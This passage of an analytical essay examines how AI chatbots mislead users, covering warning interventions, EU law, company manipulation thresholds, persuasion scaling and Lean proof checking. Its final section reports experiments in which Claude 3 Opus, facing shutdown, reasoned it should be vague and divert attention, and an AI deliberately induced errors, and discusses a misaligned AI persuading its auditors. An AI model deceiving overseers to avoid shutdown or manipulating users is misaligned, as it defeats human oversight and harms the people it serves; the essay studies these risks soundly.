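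The number of users matters to the dispute over thresholds, separately from ability. In the bell-curve model, an answerer with an ability of 2 could mislead 98% of people, which is 980 people if it has only 1,000 users. An answerer with an ability of −2 could mislead 23 million of its billion users. Some of those 23 million will never ask it anything important, and it may do far more good than harm overall. Still, the weaker system is the greater worry, and judging the two by ability alone would miss that.

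## Protecting questioners: warnings, training and legal standards

The relative view's third prediction is that if a widely used chatbot misleads people because their defences are weak, strengthening those defences should reduce the harm even if the chatbot stays the same. The puzzle experiments gave this some support, since people who learned the right answers as they went along were much less likely to follow an adviser that was always wrong. But chatbot users are rarely told the right answers, so researchers have begun testing protections that a company or school could realistically provide.

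### A warning before the conversation

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short written warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their views on a political topic, talked to an AI instructed to change their minds, and gave their views again. A randomly chosen group first read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and can be prompted to persuade or manipulate people, for instance by presenting one side of an issue.

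In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The outcome was an average of five measures, including a choice between two organisations that might receive a $100 donation. The warning reduced the AI's effect by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale (0.7 to 2.9). In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5, and the warning reduced the effect by 3.2 points, though the interval just includes zero. For another group in this experiment, who were also told which side the AI would argue for, the reduction was 3.5 points, which is not detectably different from the warning alone.

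Together, the warnings cut the change in people's views by 48.1% (36.8 to 59.5), but this estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Measured in points, the warnings reduced the change by 2.1, about a quarter of the 8.4-point average change among people who saw no warning. The two averages weight the results differently, so this comparison is also rough. Some of the 8.4 points probably had nothing to do with persuasion. The AI usually argued against a person's starting view, and people who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one the second time anyway. No warning would prevent that drift, so the warnings may have removed a larger share of the AI's real influence than either figure implies.

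Some people who had read the warning may also have been reluctant to admit that a machine had changed their minds. Still, the same models with the same instructions had less effect on people randomly assigned to read a few sentences of advice, as the relative view predicts.

### Practising as a language model

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried a more demanding approach, a game of about 15 minutes called LLMimic in which the player acts as a language model in training. Players first predict the next word in a text, then imitate example answers to questions, and finally choose which of two acceptable answers would earn the higher reward. A wrong choice worsens their score. They also write persuasive messages about losing weight and see how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details.

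The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to play the game or watch an 11-minute video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to an AI built on GPT-4o in one of three situations. It asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, or helped them book a hotel while promoting certain "featured" ones. The table shows how many people did what the AI encouraged.

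| Situation | Watched the video | Played the game |
|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 76% (41 of 54) | 69% (36 of 52) |
| Money for no cause | 32% (11 of 34) | 26% (11 of 42) |
| Hotel booking | 60% (27 of 45) | 45% (21 of 47) |
| All three | 59% (79 of 133) | 48% (68 of 141) |

Fan and colleagues report that players had 42% lower odds of going along with the AI, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The overall share of people who complied fell by less, from 59% to 48%, or about a fifth. The overall result is only just statistically significant, and none of the three situations shows a significant effect alone.

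It also isn't clear why the game worked. Players rated their own understanding of AI more highly than the video group did, but people who rated themselves higher were no better at resisting. Trust in AI fell slightly in both groups, and neither trust nor education predicted resistance. The education result fits the evidence that general schooling is a poor measure of a questioner's defences.

The request for money with no cause comes from an OpenAI test in which one AI tries to get money from another. Fan and colleagues cite a success rate of up to 57% for GPT-4o in that test, compared with 32.4% among the people who had watched the video. With only 34 people, the true rate for people like them could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 49%, which is still below 57%. The comparison is also weakened because participants knew they wouldn't lose real money, which could have made them more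 willing to give, and because the video had already made them a little less trusting, which could have made them more careful.

When an AI simulates the victim, the test measures one model's ability to manipulate relative to another's ability to resist. This test seems to have overestimated how easily people can be persuaded to hand over money. It could equally underestimate the danger to lonely or confused people, because nobody has shown that the simulated victim resembles them.

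### Discernment or general distrust

The value of a warning depends on whether it makes people better at telling good advice from bad, or merely more distrustful.

The warning studies can't settle this, because the AI was always trying to change people's minds, so the warning was always accurate. People's general trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which was not significant, but someone can trust AI in general and still discount what it tells them in the conversation after the warning. Orchinik and Rand leave to future research whether warnings also weaken beneficial persuasion. They also caution that their political topics had reasonable arguments on both sides, and that a warning might work differently when an AI is trying to change a factual belief.

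LLMimic included both good and bad requests, and its players complied less with both, by about 7 percentage points for the charity and 6 for the request with no cause. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like general resistance, though they see some signs of discernment. Among people who gave anything, players gave more to the charity than the video group did ($72 against $63) and less to the request with no cause ($43 against $61). Players also rated the hotel assistant as more truthful. I would put little weight on the amounts, because the money was imaginary and only 11 people in each group gave anything to the request with no cause.

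A warning that lowers trust in good and bad advice alike is more useful when more of the advice is bad. Suppose a user accepts 80% of all advice, good or bad, and a warning halves this to 40%. If 95 of 100 pieces of advice are good, the warning makes the user reject 38 more good pieces and only 2 more bad ones. If 50 are good, the user rejects 20 more of each. The same warning could therefore be sensible on a campaign's chatbot but harmful on a reliable medical assistant, unless the bad advice is far more dangerous than the good advice is useful.

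Some warnings don't even produce distrust. Fan and colleagues note that labelling messages as potentially biased can fail, just as labelling them as AI-generated does, perhaps because a label doesn't tell people what to do. Knowing that a machine wrote an argument also gives people no reason to think it is wrong. Orchinik and Rand's warning instead described a motive and a method, based on the theory that people resist persuasion once they recognise an attempt at it. If that is right, warnings should help least against honest mistakes, where there is no such attempt to recognise.

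An average effect also doesn't show that a warning protects the people who most need it. In the capability-gap formula with k = 1, suppose a warning raises everyone's defences by one unit. The chance of being misled falls from 50% to 27% for a person level with the answerer, but only from 98% to 95% for a person four units below it. Neither study examined people in a crisis, and a warning that works well for typical adults might barely help them.

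### Whose defences the law assumes

Lawmakers also have to decide whose ability to resist manipulation the law should assume. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the main EU rule on unfair selling, courts normally consider how a practice would affect the *average consumer*, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort that person's buying decisions. The test is a legal judgement and doesn't require a survey. Courts can also take cognitive biases into account. In a 2024 case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that such biases may impair an average consumer's decisions.

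The average-person standard fits badly with a chatbot that has a billion users. In the bell-curve model, an answerer with an ability of −2 hardly ever fools the average person, yet 23 million of its users are within its reach. But if the law banned everything that might mislead the most credulous customer, sellers could say very little, and everyone else would lose useful information.

The directive has a second standard for this problem. It applies when a practice is likely to distort the decisions only of a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the trader could reasonably foresee this. A court then asks how the practice would affect the average member of that group. This sets a lower reference point, though many members of the group will still fall below it. The standard also works best for lasting traits.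 A company can foresee that children will use a homework chatbot, but when designing the product it could not have identified a vulnerable group that would include a man whose wife died last week.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has prohibited two kinds of manipulation since February 2025. The first ban covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, to distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The second covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply whether distorting behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect, and both require that the distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

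Neither ban sets a minimum capability for the system, so a crude chatbot that talks a person with dementia out of their savings could break the law. High capability alone does not make a system unlawful if nobody has used it to harm anyone. The ban on exploiting vulnerability is close to the view that risk depends on the gap between the system and the questioner, because the same behaviour can be lawful towards one person and unlawful towards another.

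But the bans leave out much of what makes an answerer misleading. An honest error about a mole or a registration deadline can do serious damage without using a manipulative technique or exploiting a weakness. A chatbot that agrees with a manic user's delusions is a harder case. Mania may well count as a disability, but it is debatable whether a model that agrees with everybody is "exploiting" anything. It is also unclear whether grief or loneliness counts as a specific social situation. The Act's introductory text gives extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples.

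The requirement of significant harm excludes small losses, however many people suffer them. Akbulut and colleagues measured lesser harms in their experiments partly because, they argue, low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society. If a chatbot steered 23 million people into phone contracts that cost each of them €10 too much, they would lose €230 million in total, and perhaps nobody would suffer significant harm. Consumer law might cover that case, since its test is whether the practice distorted a purchase. But a claim would probably require proof that the practice could sway an average consumer, or that the people who lost money formed a vulnerable group.

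### Company thresholds for manipulation

AI companies' safety frameworks start from the model's ability instead of the user's weakness. They set out levels of dangerous ability and what the company will do when a model reaches them. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The current version (Google DeepMind, 2026), published in April, keeps that level but calls it exploratory. A model reaches this level when it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts, in a way that would reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale.

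This threshold is fixed without reference to how well humans persuade. It concerns what happens to people who use the model, so whether a model crosses it depends on who takes part in the tests. Those tests usually report averages. Suppose a model moves 2% of people by 50 points and has no effect on the rest. The average shift is 1 point, which an experiment with 500 people in each group would probably miss if individual changes typically varied by about 20 points. The model would then pass a test based only on the average, despite its large effect on that 2%.

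The new version also introduces lower "tracked" levels, which are meant to catch significant harm before it becomes severe. A tracked level would be a natural place to address danger to weaker users. So far, Google DeepMind has set these levels only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for a model's ability to evade oversight, though it says it may add others. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the earlier levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

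Google DeepMind's framework covers severe risks, and the company assigns other risks to its wider safety practices. It doesn't claim that everyone is safe below the threshold. But under the framework, a meaningful new capability or a material improvement in performance triggers a fresh assessment of an updated model. An update that made a model warmer or more eager to agree might count as neither, even if the new version endorsed delusions more often than an older one, as GPT-4o did in DelusionEval.

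The framework's security advice resembles the argument that societies adapt to persuaders. It recommends moderately strong protection against theft of a model that reaches the manipulation level, but not the most expensive measures, because the harm would develop fairly slowly and society could defend itself. That may be reasonable for a country facing a propaganda campaign, but it is less convincing for an isolated person, who can lose a great deal before society notices.

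OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, tracked persuasion on a scale from low to critical, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The company dropped persuasion when it published *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these reasons in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

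OpenAI has since addressed manipulation again in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework lists manipulation beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI defines several levels of ability for each of the other three but none for manipulation, where it describes its approach as exploratory. It thinks that monitoring a model after release may deal with these risks better than testing it beforehand.

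A good argument for this preference is that monitoring can in principle reveal harm to people who never took part in an experiment, including people in crisis. But it detects harm only after it has begun, and only the kinds the company looks for. OpenAI's description focuses on influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Its definition of severe harm includes a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. If a chatbot misled a thousand users separately, in private and about different things, it would be hard to recognise this as an incident.

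OpenAI is now rewriting the Preparedness Framework as well. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced this in August, after it concluded that a coming model might have reached its critical level for cyber capability and after another unreleased model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Neither event involved persuasion. Other developers do test for it. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities the company assesses.

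A fixed threshold is still worth having. It forces a company to test before release, to decide in advance what result would worry it, and to protect a powerful model from thieves who would use it for mass manipulation. It also suits a sudden jump in ability that would make nearly everyone vulnerable at once. But to protect weaker users, a company would also have to test the model on people in different situations, report results for the worst-affected people as well as the average, and repeat the tests when the model's manner changes. It could also change the answerer directly. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories and required nothing of the listener.

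### What it costs to protect the weakest

Making a chatbot refuse risky subjects for everyone is the simplest way to protect vulnerable users, but in *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues argue that this takes away real benefits. They cite research in which companion chatbots supported isolated people, and in some cases eased suicidal thoughts in students who had no one else to talk to. Refusing to help someone doesn't give them a friend or doctor to turn to, and they may switch to an openly available model with fewer safeguards and no monitoring. Making every reply colder isn't a solution either, because a distressed person may feel disbelieved, and people can still come to depend on a cool, formal chatbot that is always available.

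The alternative is to apply restrictions only to the people who need them, which requires identifying those people. A rule for everyone over 70 would insult most of them. Xu, Ji and colleagues object that labelling people as fragile invites *paternalism*, or overriding their choices for their own good, because a company that has labelled someone this way can ignore what that person says they need. Users also learn which disclosures trigger restrictions and stop making them, so people in trouble would hide it.

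Even a good detector would mostly flag the wrong people. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Imagine a detector that catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Among a million users:

- People at risk whom it flags: 1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350
- Others whom it flags: 998,500 × 0.05 ≈ 49,900

Only about one flagged user in 38 would be at risk, and the detector would still miss 150 people who were. Whether this is acceptable depends on how the chatbot responds to a flag. Asking 49,900 people unnecessarily how they are and mentioning a helpline would be a small burden, but locking their accounts or calling the police would be a very large one. Protection for the most vulnerable is therefore easiest to justify when it places little burden on other users, as when a chatbot encourages someone to get a second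 opinion on a diagnosis.

Xu, Ji and colleagues propose that a chatbot should respond to the situation a user appears to be in during a conversation, without diagnosing the user or keeping a permanent label. It could then give more protection to someone who fits no official category, and reduce it when the crisis passes. Children would still start with more protection because of their age. This seems better than a list of vulnerable people, but it is difficult because the model must detect a decline that may take months while remembering as little as possible about the person.

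Any system that can recognise vulnerable users can also target them. The small model that Williams and colleagues trained learned to do both with simulated users, and a company needs much the same ability to recognise vulnerable users in order to protect real ones. If the company stores what it learns, it will have a list of which users are easiest to mislead and on which subjects. That list would be valuable to a scammer, an advertiser or a later owner of the company.

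## What ordinary users' experience shows about superintelligent answerers

Researchers can only experiment on systems that exist, so any claim about how a superintelligent oracle would affect people is partly an inference from weaker systems. A common worry is that because present systems mislead some people, a stronger system could mislead more. Another common inference is reassuring, that stronger systems will leave experts mostly unharmed, as present ones do.

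A stronger system could mislead at least the same people as a weaker one, because it could give the same answers word for word. Whether it could mislead more people depends on whether the ability to mislead keeps growing. Even if it could, it might not, because a more accurate system makes fewer mistakes for people to believe, and some models, such as GPT-5.2 in the conspiracy experiments, argue for the truth even when told not to.

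The reassuring inference fails if risk depends on the capability gap. Suppose that k = 1 in the formula for the chance of misleading someone, and that a layperson's defences are 0 and an expert's are 3.

| Answerer's ability | Chance of misleading the layperson | Chance of misleading the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% |
| 6 | More than 99% | 95% |

An expert who faces an answerer with an ability of 3 is in the same position as the layperson was when the answerer's ability was 0. So on the relative view, ordinary users' experience today is better evidence about the experts' future than the experts' own experience. The experts' safety shows only that the gap still favours them, and the gap closes as answerers improve. Similarly, chess programs were beating club players long before Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the grandmasters' early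 wins were a poor guide to their later results.

Experts could still stay safe if their defences improved as fast as the answerers' ability, perhaps with AI help, or if that ability stopped growing before it exceeded those defences. But they aren't very safe now, since even the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study got fewer than half of their ratings right when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

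### Persuasion and computing power

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on advanced AI, cites an estimate that a model's persuasiveness rises by about 1.8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the computation used to train it.

The estimate comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. To isolate the effect of compute, the researchers gave open models of very different sizes the same further training in conversation. Among these models, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 pp (1.42 to 2.25), compared with 1.59 pp across all the models in the study. Among models that companies had trained further in their own ways, it added only 0.32 pp (−1.18 to 1.85), which is not a reliable effect.

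If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same 1.83 pp, doubling a shift of 9 points through compute alone would take almost five tenfold increases, or about 80,000 times as much compute. Further training can increase the shift with much less compute. The 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o equals the gain expected from about 80 times as much compute at the same rate. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier studies that training method matters more than size.

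General ability doesn't predict persuasiveness very well either. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compares AI models with campaign advertisements. In August 2025, a conversation with one of four models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points on average, while a short campaign video raised it by 13.5 points. Earlier research with an older model in a similar setting found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, and Chen and colleagues attribute the change to gains in general ability. But Grok 4, which scored well on a very hard academic exam, was the least persuasive model overall, and Claude models were the most persuasive.

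A second experiment that November tested newer models from three of the four companies and retested Grok 4. The two experiments differed in design, but including Grok 4 in both allows a rough comparison. On the minimum wage, the other models beat Grok 4 by an average of 1.2 points in August, and their successors beat it by 4.2 points in November. The larger margin may reflect progress, but chance could also explain a difference of this size.

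These figures all measure average changes of opinion among the public. They suggest that persuasiveness is still rising, but we can't use them to predict when AI will be able to mislead a dermatologist about moles.

### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

The listener might limit how far persuasion can go, however good the persuader is. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* mentions influential theories of hard psychological limits on persuasion, and Narayanan and Kapoor think human persuaders are already near the limit when they argue against someone's own interests.

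An early study, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), seemed to find such a ceiling, but it tested only single written messages. It found sharply diminishing returns from model size. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, then among the best models, were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller, which suggested that making models larger might soon stop helping. Conversations were more persuasive than single messages in the later 19-model study, where talking with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a message it had written. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%.

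The way AI beat the champion debaters is better evidence for a limit. It made about 37 factual claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, or one every 23 seconds. Doubling that rate twice would mean a claim every 6 seconds, which readers couldn't keep up with for long. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to work out what matters. Another method also seems to have diminishing returns. When a second model picked the most persuasive of a dozen or more possible replies, this added 2.3 percentage points to the effect of open models but only 0.6 to that of leading commercial ones. The commercial models' replies may have been too alike to leave much choice.

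However, the coached debaters seem to have shifted opinions more per claim than the AI did. If an AI could match them on this and still make 37 claims in a conversation, it would shift opinions by about 17 or 18 percentage points, assuming 2.6 points for each doubling in the number of claims. The AI that beat the debaters shifted them by about 14. This is a large extrapolation from the data, but it suggests that AI has not yet reached the limit of persuasion. The 19-model study estimated that its best combination of model, instructions and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

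People who doubt that persuasion has a low ceiling also point out that history's best persuaders show only what humans have managed so far. No human can think for hours between two sentences of a conversation, or rehearse each reply on a simulation of the listener. Nobody has shown that such a simulation would be accurate enough to help much, but it would be odd if the best human persuaders had already reached the limit.

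A ceiling on persuasion would be only partly reassuring, because an answerer can often mislead people without overcoming any resistance. In the puzzle experiments, GPT-4.5 won about nine in ten disagreements with people who were unsure of the answer and had received no feedback, so a stronger system could do only slightly better with them. It could improve much more with people who now know enough to notice a false answer, and it could mislead them simply by knowing more than they do.

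### Mathematicians as the weaker party

This is already happening in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of results by an internal AI model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) says that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems".

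Specialists had failed for decades to solve some of these problems. A specialist who reads one of the proofs is therefore a little like the patient with the mole, facing a long, fluent argument from a system that can do something they can't. The specialist can at least check the argument line by line, but if a careful check took one week per manuscript, one person would need nearly 14 years to check all 722.

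Less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, such as a plus where there should be a minus. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Nothing suggests that the model was trying to deceive anyone. But a small slip in a long proof is easy for a tired reader to miss, and a reader who trusted the first manuscript would have no reason to doubt the two that built on it.

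### What a proof checker protects

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains. The three that OpenAI withdrew did not. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check that each step follows from earlier ones. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

Lean applies the same rules to a student's proof and a superintelligent system's, however eloquent either is. The capability gap therefore doesn't matter for the narrow question of whether a proof establishes a particular statement. A mathematician can rely on a proof that Lean has checked even if they could never have found it and perhaps can't even follow it. This kind of checking is also becoming easier to get. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) offers instructions that any mathematician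 with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results.

The checker does not protect people from misunderstanding what Lean has proved. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A natural-looking version in Lean accidentally allows zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, so people would discover the mistake. A mistake that made a statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

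Sometimes the code covers less than the paper does. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code for about 38 does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a lesser result from the paper. In December, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, the claim that every smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is equivalent to the ordinary one. According to a public build report, Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the papers go further and conclude that infinitely many exist. A reader who hears that "the proof is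 checked in Lean" could easily assume that Lean checked every result in the paper.

Even reading the statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's post reports that its writer, a mathematician, had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. Avigad and colleagues fear that rushing to formalize all of mathematics could do lasting damage.

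The checker also has to work, and someone has to run it. Lean has had at least one bug that undermined its guarantee. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, too many for the Xena writer's own computer, so Anthropic lent a more powerful one. Using Anthropic's computer is reasonable when the only worry is an honest mistake. If the AI might tamper with the result, the reviewer would need a machine that neither the AI nor its developer controls, and preferably a second checker written by other people.

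### Questions without a checker

Most questions about health, money or politics have no equivalent of a proof checker like Lean, which works because the statement is exact, everyone accepts the rules and the proof contains everything relevant. Whether a mole is malignant depends on its cells, which no argument can contain. People can still check some answers independently, but the checks vary a great deal.

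| Question | Independent check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does this proof establish this statement? | A proof checker | The statement may not be the one the reader had in mind |
| When is the deadline to register to vote? | The election office | The voter may see no reason to look |
| Is this mole malignant? | A biopsy | False reassurance may stop the patient from having one |
| Should I move my pension? | Returns over many years | The result comes too late and depends partly on luck |
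| Should the minimum wage rise? | Studies of its effects | People disagree about which effects matter most |

A partial check can still be very valuable. If it catches 90% of misleading answers, however convincing they are, it cuts the chance of one getting through to a tenth. For the expert with defences of 3, that chance falls from 5% to 0.5% when the answerer's ability is 0, and from 95% to 9.5% when it is 6. It cannot exceed 10%, no matter how capable the answerer becomes. Expert knowledge sets no such limit, because a capable enough answerer can always get past it. Independent checks would therefore still be useful after AI had surpassed the last human able to judge its answers unaided.

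The 10% limit assumes that the answerer doesn't choose which questions it gets wrong. An answerer that wanted to mislead people and knew what the check covered would put its false answers in the tenth that the check misses.

### Mistakes and aims

Ordinary users have rarely faced an answerer that chooses its false answers carefully. Many of the harms they have suffered came from errors or from a chatbot's readiness to agree with them. The classic argument about oracles concerns a system that pursues its own aims and picks its answers for their effect on the reader, so users' experience is an imperfect guide to the risk from such a system.

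Research findings about questioners should apply fairly well to superintelligent answerers. Whatever the reason for a false answer, people find it hard to tell true claims from false ones, and they become less careful when the answerer has a good record. In the puzzle experiments, people could not tell whether the adviser was mistaken or lying.

How often people come to harm is much harder to extrapolate. A more capable system without aims of its own will probably make fewer mistakes, so today's error rates may overstate the danger. A system with its own aims could give excellent answers for years and mislead people only once, about something important. Today's harms would then greatly understate the danger, because the good answers would have led people to trust the bad one.

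Some experiments partly remove this difference by giving a model an aim. Bengio and colleagues list a study in which 108 people spent half an hour on realistic tasks with 40,000-word documents and a $30 incentive. An AI that tried to cause errors raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. In another experiment, researchers told Claude 3 Opus to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages suggesting that they would shut it down. In its written reasoning, it concluded that it should be vague and divert attention from what it had done. These results show that models can mislead people to pursue a goal, but in at least the Claude experiment, the researchers supplied the goal.

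Training might also produce something similar unintentionally. Bengio and colleagues warn that training on people's ratings may reward a model for manipulating them. Sycophancy is perhaps the mildest case. A sycophantic model may have no plan, but its answers depend on how the reader will react, so it is closer to the oracle in the classic argument than a model that misreads a photograph is.

The difference between an AI's mistakes and its aims matters most to the people who judge whether a powerful system is safe. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with its overseers', could persuade its auditors. These auditors would be experts, and their record with weaker systems might make them confident. But with a superintelligent answerer they would be like laypeople, so they would need tests whose results they could trust without relying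 on the system's explanation.
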